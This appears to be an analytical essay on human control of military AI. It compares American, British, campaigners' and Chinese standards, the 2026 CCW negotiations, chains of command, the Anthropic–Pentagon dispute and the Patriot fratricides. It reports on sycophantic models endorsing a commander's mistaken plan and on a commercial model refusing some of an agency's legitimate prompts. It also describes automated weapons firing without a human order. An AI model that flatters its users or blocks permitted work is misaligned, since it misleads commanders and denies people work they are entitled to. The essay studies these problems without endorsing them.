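The United States objects to the word "control". In a 2018 paper for the CCW, American officials argued that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment, if he approved its recommendations by reflex. They also argued that automation could help a commander carry out her intentions more exactly. Their first point is very close to Article 36's complaint about the person who presses a button on a computer's instructions, so both sides agree that human approval alone isn't enough. They disagree about what happens after launch. A commander who exercises excellent judgment at launch but has no power over the weapon two hours later could meet the American standard but not the campaigners'. A UN researcher quoted by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven preferred "control" for a similar reason, as she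 found "judgment" more passive.

Britain's promise to keep humans involved in attacks has weakened over time. In June 2013 a minister told the House of Commons that no planned offensive system would be able to attack targets without human involvement. According to Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), he added that a few defensive systems could run automatically, but a person always set the parameters. In its 2022 Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy, the government called it unacceptable for systems to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement".

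"Involvement" is weaker than "control", since a lawyer who approved a weapon's manual was involved in its use but did not control it. The British term "context-appropriate" is easier to defend, as is the American "appropriate", because one rule would not suit every weapon. In UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, British campaigners welcomed the admission that a limit was needed, but complained that the policy lacked detail.

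Other states want the line in a treaty. Before the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating one, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters of a binding instrument. Belgium belongs to NATO, as does Denmark, which had earlier told other states that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control. US allies are therefore divided, and many of the treaty's supporters are not Western. A comparison with Chinese war control therefore needs to specify which Western view of human control it uses.

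### Objections to the standard

The most common objection is that "meaningful" has no agreed definition. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, a 2025 philosophy paper, still describes the concept as "relatively vague and contested" in law. The danger is that governments could sign the same treaty, interpret it differently, and build very different weapons.

Article 36 never thought the phrase "meaningful human control" was enough. It wanted governments to spell out the requirements, and offered its own three as a start. The ICRC has gone further by recommending rules that limit how weapons are used and don't include the word "meaningful". Diplomats can negotiate a maximum number of hours, square kilometres or engagements, and lawyers can later argue about whether an army exceeded it. This answers the objection that the phrase is vague, but it also means that the restriction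 comes mostly from the limits rather than the phrase.

A more practical objection is that the standard would outlaw defences that already save lives, such as the automatic guns that protect ships from missiles. For these guns, the proposed rules mostly describe good existing practice. Article 36 discussed the guns in 2013 and did not ask navies to scrap them. It noted the argument that they are lawful because the operator understands the sensors and controls where and for how long the guns run, but it criticised British doctrine for giving no guidance on setting those limits. The ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons now in use have a human supervisor who can intervene, and that most operate only where there are no civilians. Mines are the main exception.

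The objection is stronger for tanks. Some carry active protection systems, which shoot down incoming rockets and count as autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition. Tanks also fight in towns, so a strict rule against using autonomous weapons near civilians would make crews switch this protection off where they might need it most. The ICRC asks for a "combination" of limits, which may allow an exception, but a treaty would have to state it.

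The hardest objection to requiring human control is that it does not guarantee better results. The Ranger officer in Afghanistan had full control, and his men still fired on their own side. Experiments suggest that people supervising fast machines may trust them too readily. If machines one day made fewer mistakes than soldiers, insisting on human control would lead to more deaths.

Article 36's best reply concerns proportionality. No formula determines how much civilian harm is excessive for a given military advantage. People have to weigh the two, and their decisions and arguments gradually shape the law. A machine that applied a fixed answer would replace that process, even if the answer was sensible. This argument is persuasive for an attack on a command post in a block of flats, but much less so for a missile over open sea, where there is little to weigh. It also doesn't satisfy someone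 who cares only about the number of dead, for whom the case for human control depends on how well people and machines perform and could weaken as machines improve.

### The negotiations

From 2024 a group of government experts under the CCW worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair revised as the talks went on. Under its two tiers, states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with the law of war and regulate the others. By 2025 the draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This phrase combined the British term "context-appropriate", the American term "judgement" and the campaigners' term "control", so each side could accept it while keeping its own interpretation. But Løvold, who writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes the report that the experts adopted in September 2026 as heavily watered down.

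The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, moved faster, though its resolutions on the subject are not binding. In December 2025 the full Assembly adopted the resolution urging the CCW to complete its work, by a margin similar to the committee's vote in November. The United States had voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions, but this time it joined Russia in voting against.

Neither the United States nor China endorsed the declaration from the third international summit on responsible military AI, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The non-binding declaration affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, and 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it. At the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024, the United States was among about 60 countries that endorsed a similar document, but China was not.

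Russia blocked the agenda when the CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva in November 2026. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. But the CCW decides by consensus. By Thursday evening, according to Løvold, delegates had put square brackets, which mark disputed text, around all the operative parts of the proposal. Some wanted to "consider and formulate" where others wanted to "negotiate". The draft now also suggested that the protocol would mainly clarify existing law.

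The treaty's supporters made concessions through the night of Friday 20 November. At about two in the morning they were offering to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", without saying whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", though the CCW's own full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". Both expressions were gone by half past three, and states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. This wording did not mention the two tiers, a ban on some weapons and limits on the rest, or promise a binding text.

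Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be seen as falling short. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The ICRC's assessment seems fairer, because any single country can still stop the CCW from adopting binding rules in 2028.

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. Most states did this in 1997, when they banned anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty because they found the CCW's restrictions on landmines too weak. The ICRC credits that treaty with a vast fall in the number of victims, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way could bind Austria and Brazil and put some pressure on everyone else, but it would probably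 begin without the three militaries whose weapons matter most.

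## Whom a military AI should obey

The Chinese, American and campaigners' standards all place the machine under human control, but they offer little guidance on whose orders it should follow when people disagree. Armies settle such conflicts by rank and law as they arise, whereas the designers of a military AI have to settle them in advance by deciding whose login the system accepts, which instruction prevails when two conflict, and who may change its settings or switch it off. The system will then obey anyone with those permissions, including someone using a general's stolen password.

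### The Party's army

The PLA belongs to the Chinese Communist Party rather than to the Chinese state. The Party calls this its absolute leadership of the army. Mao Zedong said in 1938 that the Party commands the gun and must never let the gun command the Party.

The Party leads the army from inside. In regiments and larger units, a commander shares the leadership with a political commissar of equal standing. The commander runs military operations, and the commissar looks after loyalty, discipline and personnel. Both sit on a Party committee that makes the important decisions collectively, though in an emergency the two may act first and report to the committee afterwards. The final authority in a Chinese unit may therefore be a committee rather than one person.

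Under China's chairman responsibility system, one person, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, commands all the armed forces and decides every major question of defence. The 1982 constitution already made the chairman responsible for the commission's work, but Xi Jinping has given the rule much more force. *China's Military Decision-making in Times of Crisis and Conflict* (Kamphausen, 2023) describes how Xi revived the system "under his sole leadership" while purging rival and potentially disloyal officers.

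By August 2026, according to Lim, the purges had left the seven-member commission with only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. In January the defence ministry had announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. They were the last two men at the top of the PLA with much operational experience, and the reasons for their fall are still uncertain. Lim suggests that Xi either accepts the harm to readiness in order to secure loyalty, or regards the commission as increasingly ceremonial because operational authority now runs through him and his personal staff.

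China's published statements on military AI don't apply this structure to software. But it is natural to infer that the chairman would hold the highest permission in a Chinese system, and that a commander might need his commissar or committee to agree to some uses of the system.

### Civilian command and the responsible person

The American president is commander in chief, but officers swear their oath to the Constitution, not to him. The White House's June 2026 memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, traces the chain from the American people through their elected president to the soldier.

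American commanders delegate by stating their intent, a short account of an operation's purpose and the result they want. Subordinates may change the method but not the purpose. Suppose a colonel tells a captain to hold a bridge so that the brigade can cross the river by dusk. If the captain arrives to find the bridge destroyed, she should look for a ford so the brigade can still cross by dusk.

Under the PLA's internal regulations, if events make a subordinate's orders impossible to carry out and he can't reach his superior, he should similarly act on the superior's overall intent and report afterwards. The two armies differ here more in habit than in principle, because American officers train to use discretion routinely, while the Chinese rule is for emergencies.

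American soldiers must obey lawful orders, and they may presume that an order is lawful without checking its finer legal points. But they must refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war. The Pentagon gives the example of an order to fire on shipwrecked sailors. Obedience is no defence if a person of ordinary sense would have known that the order was unlawful. Lieutenant William Calley argued that he had followed orders when his platoon killed villagers at My Lai, in Vietnam, in 1968, but a court martial convicted him of murder.

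Meaningful human control is not an army's doctrine, so it does not set out a chain of command. Its advocates start with the people who plan and carry out an attack. The law of war binds those people directly, whatever their rank, and a superior's order does not excuse a plainly criminal act. This implies that a military AI should obey the law first, the person responsible for the attack second and that person's superior third. But this ranking is an inference, because Article 36 and the ICRC wrote about the conditions for an attack, not disobedience.

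### When orders conflict

Suppose a government has ordered its navy to hold fire in a crowded strait. A captain there sees a foreign warship closing on her ship and tells a group of armed drones to attack it.

In the PLA, the centre's orders prevail. Absolute leadership and the chairman's authority leave little room for any other answer, and China's 2025 white paper calls for human control of weapons "to prevent unauthorized actions". We can safely infer that the PLA would want the drones to reject the captain's order. War control also requires this, because leaders can't limit a war if their captains are free to widen it.

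American rules also put the higher order first, but commanders keep a right and a duty to defend their units. If the warship was about to fire, the captain could lawfully order the attack. A drone that rejected her order because of the general instruction to hold fire would be obeying the president, but the navy might lose a ship as a result. This implies that software should accept her judgment within limits, and those limits have to allow for self-defence.

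The proposals for meaningful human control don't address disputes between levels of command. Under them, control depends on understanding the target and its surroundings, which the captain is more likely to do than anyone in the capital. But understanding a target doesn't give anyone permission to attack it. At most, the standard supports letting either the captain or someone in the capital stop the attack.

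If the highest authority ordered an American crew, through the proper channels, to fire on survivors in the water, the crew would have to refuse. This duty falls on people, and no American text extends it to software, so what it implies for AI is again an inference. On an ordinary ship, carrying out an unlawful order takes many people, any of whom may refuse. If an admiral can instruct the drones directly, nobody is left to refuse. A military that takes the duty seriously therefore has a reason to route orders to the drones through someone who can refuse them.

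Advocates of meaningful human control would also want the operator to refuse, because the law of war prohibits the act and binds her. But their standard alone does not prevent the crime. An admiral who knew exactly what the drones would do, gave the order himself and accepted responsibility for it would meet all three of Article 36's requirements.

The white paper requires military AI to comply with humanitarian law, and China's criminal law punishes soldiers who abuse civilians or prisoners, but it also punishes soldiers who disobey orders in wartime. Under the PLA's internal regulations, a subordinate who thinks an order doesn't fit the facts is supposed to object, then carry it out unless his superior changes it. None of these provisions covers what a soldier should do when obeying would be a crime. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing,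 and the authorities expelled him from the Party and imprisoned him. That was a domestic crackdown long ago, not a war, but it suggests that a Chinese military AI would not have the right to refuse the chairman's orders.

The last conflict arises when it is unclear who is in charge. In August 1991 a group that included the Soviet defence minister detained President Gorbachev in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Some crews sided with Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, who opposed the coup. Software that checked only whether an order had come from the defence ministry would have carried out the plotters' orders.

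American law specifies who takes over if the president dies, and military rules do the same for commanders. These rules are less useful when people dispute who is in charge. If two people claimed the presidency, Congress and the courts might need weeks to choose between them. The White House's definition refers to a "properly designated" succession of people, which assumes that any such dispute has already been settled.

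The Party has no published order of succession for the chairman, and Lim argues that a commission of two can't function as a Party committee. Concentrating authority in Xi makes it easy to say whom a Chinese system should obey while he is in office, but very hard if he is suddenly gone. Lower down, units have paired leaders, so a commissar can carry on if the commander is killed. But if the two disagree and the committee can't meet, a machine that accepts orders from both has no way to choose between them.

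The simplest rule comes from the principle of meaningful human control, under which there should be no attack unless a responsible person is in control. The ICRC already wants weapons to be able to neutralise themselves when nobody can supervise them. Extending that rule to a disputed chain of command is an inference, and it needs an exception so that a ship's missile defences don't shut down when politicians at home dispute an election result.

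### Commanders the Party does not trust

The PLA insists in public that a human commander will remain between the chairman and the machine. Lim searched more than 145,000 articles that the *PLA Daily* published between January 2018 and June 2026, and found about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. The number that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision over AI-enabled operations, or responsibility for that decision, was 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. The usual argument was that only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. Operational language was well over 20 times as common as the language of Party control.

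The counts come from searches for keywords and combinations of nearby phrases, such as "the commander decides". No person or automated classifier sorted the articles, so the counts measure how often the newspaper uses certain wording, not what each article argues. Over the same period, articles mentioning AI increased from 967 to 2,513 and those linking AI to command roughly tripled, so the reassurance grew only a little faster than coverage of the subject.

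Lim also cautions that an official newspaper can't show what officers privately believe, and that operational language can serve a political purpose. An officer who defends the commander's role against algorithms is also defending his profession against political interference.

Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) suspect that the leadership has something else in mind. According to Lim's summary of their *Foreign Affairs* article, *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), China's leaders don't fully trust the PLA's chain of command and may look to AI decision support to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

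The idea that AI is meant to replace distrusted officers' judgment rests on what the PLA tries to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 for command, intelligence, targeting and related systems. *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, published by The Decoder, lists "autonomous decision-making systems" among the things the PLA is experimenting with. A request for a prototype doesn't prove that the PLA will use it in war, and is weak evidence of why the PLA wants it. Replacing officers' judgment is a plausible reading of the requests, but the PLA has not announced it as a goal.

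Lim treats the newspaper's position as a reason to doubt that this substitution would succeed, because the institution has never publicly accepted it. But the two bodies of evidence are easier to reconcile than he suggests, because a commander can formally keep the final decision while his superiors expect him to follow the computer's recommendation. In a purged army, an officer who rejected that recommendation and then lost a battle would struggle to justify his choice.

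Lim's better argument is that officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a strong incentive to report that everything is going well. Their reports on readiness, supplies and personnel feed the decision-support software that is supposed to make up for the officers' weaknesses. New disciplinary regulations at the end of 2025 warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", so the leadership evidently knows about the problem.

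The *PLA Daily* discusses bad data and dishonest reporting separately. Articles linking AI to the quality of its data rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, and terms for false or concealed reporting appear in 50 to 70 articles a year. Lim found no article connecting the fear created by the purges with the data military AI depends on. He concedes that the editors could hardly print such an article, so its absence doesn't prove that officers haven't seen the connection.

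He gives a good reason to expect corrupted data, but doesn't identify a system that has produced wrong results because of it. His argument also applies mainly to software that relies on officers' honesty, such as a program that estimates whether a colonel's brigade is ready to fight. Software that recognises ships from sensor data doesn't rely on it.

AI models can also be sycophantic. Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* reports on a 2026 *PLA Daily* article about models that agree with users even when the users are plainly wrong. The article attributed this behavior to how developers train models, including their use of human feedback. In a headquarters, such a model could distort its assessments and ignore alternatives to support a choice the commander had already made.

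This danger exists in any army, and it shows that a military AI can be too obedient. A general who asks whether his plan will work needs an honest answer, even if it is unwelcome. The danger is probably greatest where subordinates are already afraid to contradict their leader, because they would supply false reports and the model would confidently endorse the plan based on them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

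In the United States, the main dispute has been over how much say a model's maker should have in its use. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

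The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept.

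Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of sensitive military systems.

Anthropic had less power over operations than the word "veto" suggests. The California court found that the two restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivering it. It could change Claude's behaviour only by training a new version, which the Pentagon would test before use.

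The Pentagon had two more specific complaints. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call them in real time for permission to depart from one of the limits. If so, the arrangement was unworkable, because no officer should have to call a company in the middle of a battle, even for an exception to a ban. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

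Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August 2026 the California court set aside one designation and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold a second designation under a broader 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing functions the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

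The judges disagreed about whether training a model can count as manipulating it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions indefinitely. The majority considered the company's good intentions irrelevant because the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

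The second designation therefore still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

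While the courts were considering the dispute, the White House turned the Pentagon's complaint into general policy. Under its June memorandum, agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of a military AI system, disable it, degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but may grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its client note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), interprets these requirements as directed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

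The bar on outside interference makes sense for a remote off switch, because no army should depend on a weapon that its supplier, or a hacker who had broken into the supplier, could turn off. But The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that the bar would also prevent a company from withdrawing a deployed model on its own, even if it had safety concerns about how the military was using it.

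The clause is less clear about refusals that a developer has trained into a model before delivery. They are not unapproved modifications if the government knew about them when it accepted the model. But they might count as a company's ability to "prevent use", and the D.C. Circuit's view of training suggests that some judges would agree. The memorandum also calls for military AI to be "steerable", meaning that its internal behaviour can be shaped to pursue given objectives. It doesn't specify whether the supplier or the government should be able to do this.

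### Do built-in refusals protect the law or usurp command?

Developers train commercial models to decline some requests. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Nobody alleged malice, but a similar delay on a battlefield could cost lives.

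Those who think an AI usurps command when it refuses an order argue first that its makers are not accountable. Voters can remove a president and a court martial can try an officer, but neither has authority over the engineers who decided what the model would refuse. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects to the uncertainty created when the supplier of an essential system "reserves control over lawful military uses". A commander may also have intelligence that the model hasn't received, so a strike that the model classifies as unlawful may be lawful. And an enemy who discovered what made the model refuse could trigger refusals deliberately, for example by painting red crosses on ammunition lorries.

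Unpredictability makes all this worse. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Her description is fair, but it applies to every supplier's models, and removing a model's refusals wouldn't make it predictable.

The opposite answer is that a commander has no authority to order a war crime, so a model that refuses such an order does not reduce his authority. The White House's definition limits the chain of command to lawful objectives. Soldiers can already refuse unlawful orders, and a machine that replaces them removes that check unless its designers build in a similar one. Punishing suppliers could discourage them from doing so. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's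 argument that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Henderson likewise warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

The Anthropic dispute is a poor test of this argument because it was not about unlawful orders. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, and Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews. Anthropic's limits were stricter than the law, and they were in a contract, not in the model. The elected government should choose among lawful weapons, and Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. A company may still decline to sell for certain purposes, and the government may buy elsewhere. The courts have not yet settled how far the government may also penalise the company.

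An AI's refusal to obey an order is easiest to defend when the order is unlawful on its face, because a soldier would also have a duty to refuse it. Such refusals would not stop most war crimes, since a model given only a set of coordinates cannot tell whether they mark a command post or a hospital. The PLA could also use refusals to protect only the leadership's authority, by building a system that refuses every strike the central leadership has not authorised, whether or not the strike is lawful.

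The value of a model's refusal also depends on who can override it. If the officer who gave the order can do so alone, the refusal won't stop an officer determined to commit a crime. If nobody can, a mistaken refusal could lose a ship. It would be better to send the refused order to a second officer with independent authority to allow or forbid it. A person would once again have the duty to refuse a criminal order, and a court could punish that person for allowing it.

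## When a military AI may act without a fresh order

Pre-delegation is permission given in advance to use force when stated conditions are met. Armies have long depended on it. A sentry ordered to shoot anyone who climbs the fence after dark doesn't call his captain before firing. But if the climber is a lost child, he will probably realise that the order wasn't meant for her. A machine given the same order will fire on the child unless its designers planned for that case.

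Without a fresh order, a military AI might shoot down a missile in flight, finish an attack after the radio fails, strike first to keep the initiative or call off an attack. These acts are very different, and a government could sensibly allow some and forbid others.

### Defence against an incoming attack

American policy is most permissive about defence. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive exempts some defensive weapons from senior review if an operator supervises them and they target "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people. A weapon protecting a base or a crewed ship qualifies for the exemption only if it is used for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which come too fast or in too great a number for a crew to handle one by one.

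The exemption was narrower in the 2012 version of the directive than in the 2023 version. Scharre (2023), who helped write the 2012 version as head of the Pentagon's working group, reads it in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* as requiring people to be in the same place as the weapon, so that they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version allows "networked defense", in which the weapon may be away from the people overseeing it.

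| | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Bases exempt from review | Those with people, defended on site | Those with people, even if the weapon is elsewhere on a network |
| Ships and vehicles exempt from review | Those with a crew, defended by weapons on board | Those with a crew, defended from on board or over a network, and those without a crew |
| Lost communications | A separate rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms | No separate rule |
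| Limits on each engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Who asks for a waiver | Three officials together | Any one of four officials |

The condition about time-critical or saturation attacks does not apply to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. A supervised gun guarding an uncrewed boat can therefore be exempt from senior review even if its operators ashore would have time to approve every shot. The reason for this leniency is not obvious, since nobody on the boat would die if the gun fired too late.

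An exempt weapon must still pass testing and legal review. Officials must document why it is exempt before development and again before fielding. Commanders need senior approval to use it outside the exempt purposes. For example, if a gun is exempt because it defends a ship, they need that approval to use it against lorries ashore.

The Pentagon sometimes overstates how much human control its directive requires. An official told NOTUS in 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive contains no such rule, and the automatic guns it exempts can fire without anyone's approval.

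Pentagon leaders are also pressing officials to approve defensive weapons faster. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo from Hegseth, dated 5 November 2026, told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". The memo followed a surge in unauthorised drone flights over American bases and was meant to speed up a slow approval process. It applies to human decisions and does not authorise any machine to fire. But an official who refuses a request now creates a record that his superiors may hold against him, so he has more reason to approve it.

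The Chinese and Western positions are closest on defence against incoming missiles. Destroying a missile in flight seldom widens a war, so the Chinese doctrine of war control allows it, and China's 2022 paper warned against weakening legitimate defence. Most advocates of meaningful human control also accept automatic guns on ships at sea. Aircraft with people inside are a harder problem, because they also count as "materiel".

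### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British board of inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's automatic identification signal had probably failed, and the Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew lacked wider information about which aircraft were flying. They had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired. The board thought that if the crew had waited,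 the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which a Patriot system mistook for a ballistic missile on 2 April. Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) recounts that after the Tornado's loss, the Army kept its launchers on standby so that they couldn't fire immediately. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready, although nobody had given the order to fire. The Army had added a human step as a safeguard, but the people taking it did not realise that it was the last one before firing.

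In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot units, so even a very small error rate was likely to result in deaths. The board also credited the Patriots with intercepting nine ballistic missiles. It found that the batteries ran largely automatically, a design intended for heavy missile attacks that Iraq never mounted, and recommended giving operators more control.

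The record shows that supervision is weak protection when the supervisor has a minute to decide, has little information and has been trained to trust the machine. It doesn't show that automatic defence is worse than manual defence, because nobody knows how many missiles or friendly aircraft a manual crew would have hit. The better safeguard would have been for commanders to match the software and its settings beforehand to the small number of missiles Iraq was firing and the very large number of friendly aircraft overhead.

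The 2023 directive does not require senior review for this use of a supervised weapon. Senator Gallego's first question to Hegseth in June 2026 was how the updated directive would prevent autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake.

### After communications fail

In 2012 the US Department of Defense required semi-autonomous weapons carried by or built into unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed or deteriorated, they would engage only targets an authorised operator had already selected. A drone that lost its link could finish attacking the tank its operator had chosen, but couldn't select another target.

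The 2023 directive omits that sentence but reaches a similar result through its definitions. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to act as an autonomous weapon. A drone designed to choose new targets when an enemy jams it therefore counts as an autonomous weapon and needs senior review unless another exemption applies. The practical change is probably small, because even in 2012 senior officials could approve weapons outside the standard categories. Scharre's notes, which cover only the most significant changes, do not mention this one.

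The old sentence was still worth keeping because it gave a plain rule for what happens when the link fails. An engineer can build to that rule, and a tester can switch off the link and see whether the drone follows it. The definition is harder to test because it depends on what the weapon is "intended" to do.

Both versions let a weapon finish an attack on a target selected earlier. This is reasonable, since otherwise an enemy could stop every attack by jamming the link. But a drone that loses sight of its target has to recognise it again. Suppose an operator selects a lorry, the link fails, and the lorry drives under some trees. Half a minute later a similar lorry comes out on the other side. If it is a different lorry, the drone would be attacking something no operator chose. Neither version specifies how certain the identification must be.

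The directive's other restraint is its limits on time and area, which apply to every weapon it covers, including the exempt defensive ones. A weapon with no communications link must end the engagement if it can't stay within them. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons with no limits on time and area. He also points out that tests once had to "ensure" that weapons met these limits and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. The new wording is weaker but more accurate, because testing cannot guarantee how a weapon will behave in battle.

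China's doctrine of war control and its condition that people be able to suspend any acceptable weapon both imply that a drone should stop when it loses contact. But under PLA rules, a subordinate who can't reach his superior should follow the superior's overall intent. A commander expecting heavy jamming would want his drones to do the same, since an enemy could otherwise disable them all just by cutting contact. China's published statements don't resolve this conflict.

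### Striking first

The American exemptions do not cover striking first. For bases and crewed ships, they cover weapons that "intercept attempted" attacks, which suggests that the attack must have begun. A missile launcher still on the ground would not qualify. The exemption for weapons defending uncrewed vehicles lacks this wording, so an official could stretch "defending" to include attacking a launcher that seemed about to fire. Any other autonomous weapon meant for a first strike needs senior review or a waiver, and political leaders still decide whether to start a war.

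Chinese doctrine gives reasons both to wait for an order and to act without one. War control favours holding fire until the leadership decides, because an early shot could start or widen a war it wanted to avoid. The PLA's emphasis on seizing the initiative favours speed, because the chance to strike an enemy who is still assembling his forces may pass before a message can reach Beijing and a reply can come back.

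Pre-delegation could reconcile the two. The leadership would set the conditions for a strike in advance, and software would order the strike as soon as they were met. PLA staffs are already supposed to prepare contingency plans for leaders to choose from, and letting preset conditions determine which plan is used would be a small change. But the leaders would be deciding before they knew the circumstances. For example, they might authorise an attack if a foreign fleet crosses a certain line and launches aircraft. A fleet that crossed the line to avoid a typhoon and launched a helicopter to rescue a sailor would meet both conditions, even if it had no intention of attacking.

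A condition based on what the enemy has done, such as firing a missile, is much safer than one based on a forecast of what he will do. The early strikes that the three officers at Shijiazhuang described in 2010 would rest on a forecast. If one program made that forecast and another acted on it, the centre would no longer make the decision that war control most firmly reserves for it.

PLA writers disagree about how much decision-making to give machines. Kania's 2017 report *Battlefield Singularity* cites Chen Hanghui of the PLA's Army Command College, who expected combat to become too fast for the human brain, forcing people to hand much of their decision-making to intelligent machines. In the *PLA Daily*'s 2021 exchange, Liang was closer to this view than Hong. The scientists at the National University of Defense Technology wanted to keep human judgment while gaining the speed of automation,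 and the *PLA Daily* has increasingly stressed the commander's final authority.

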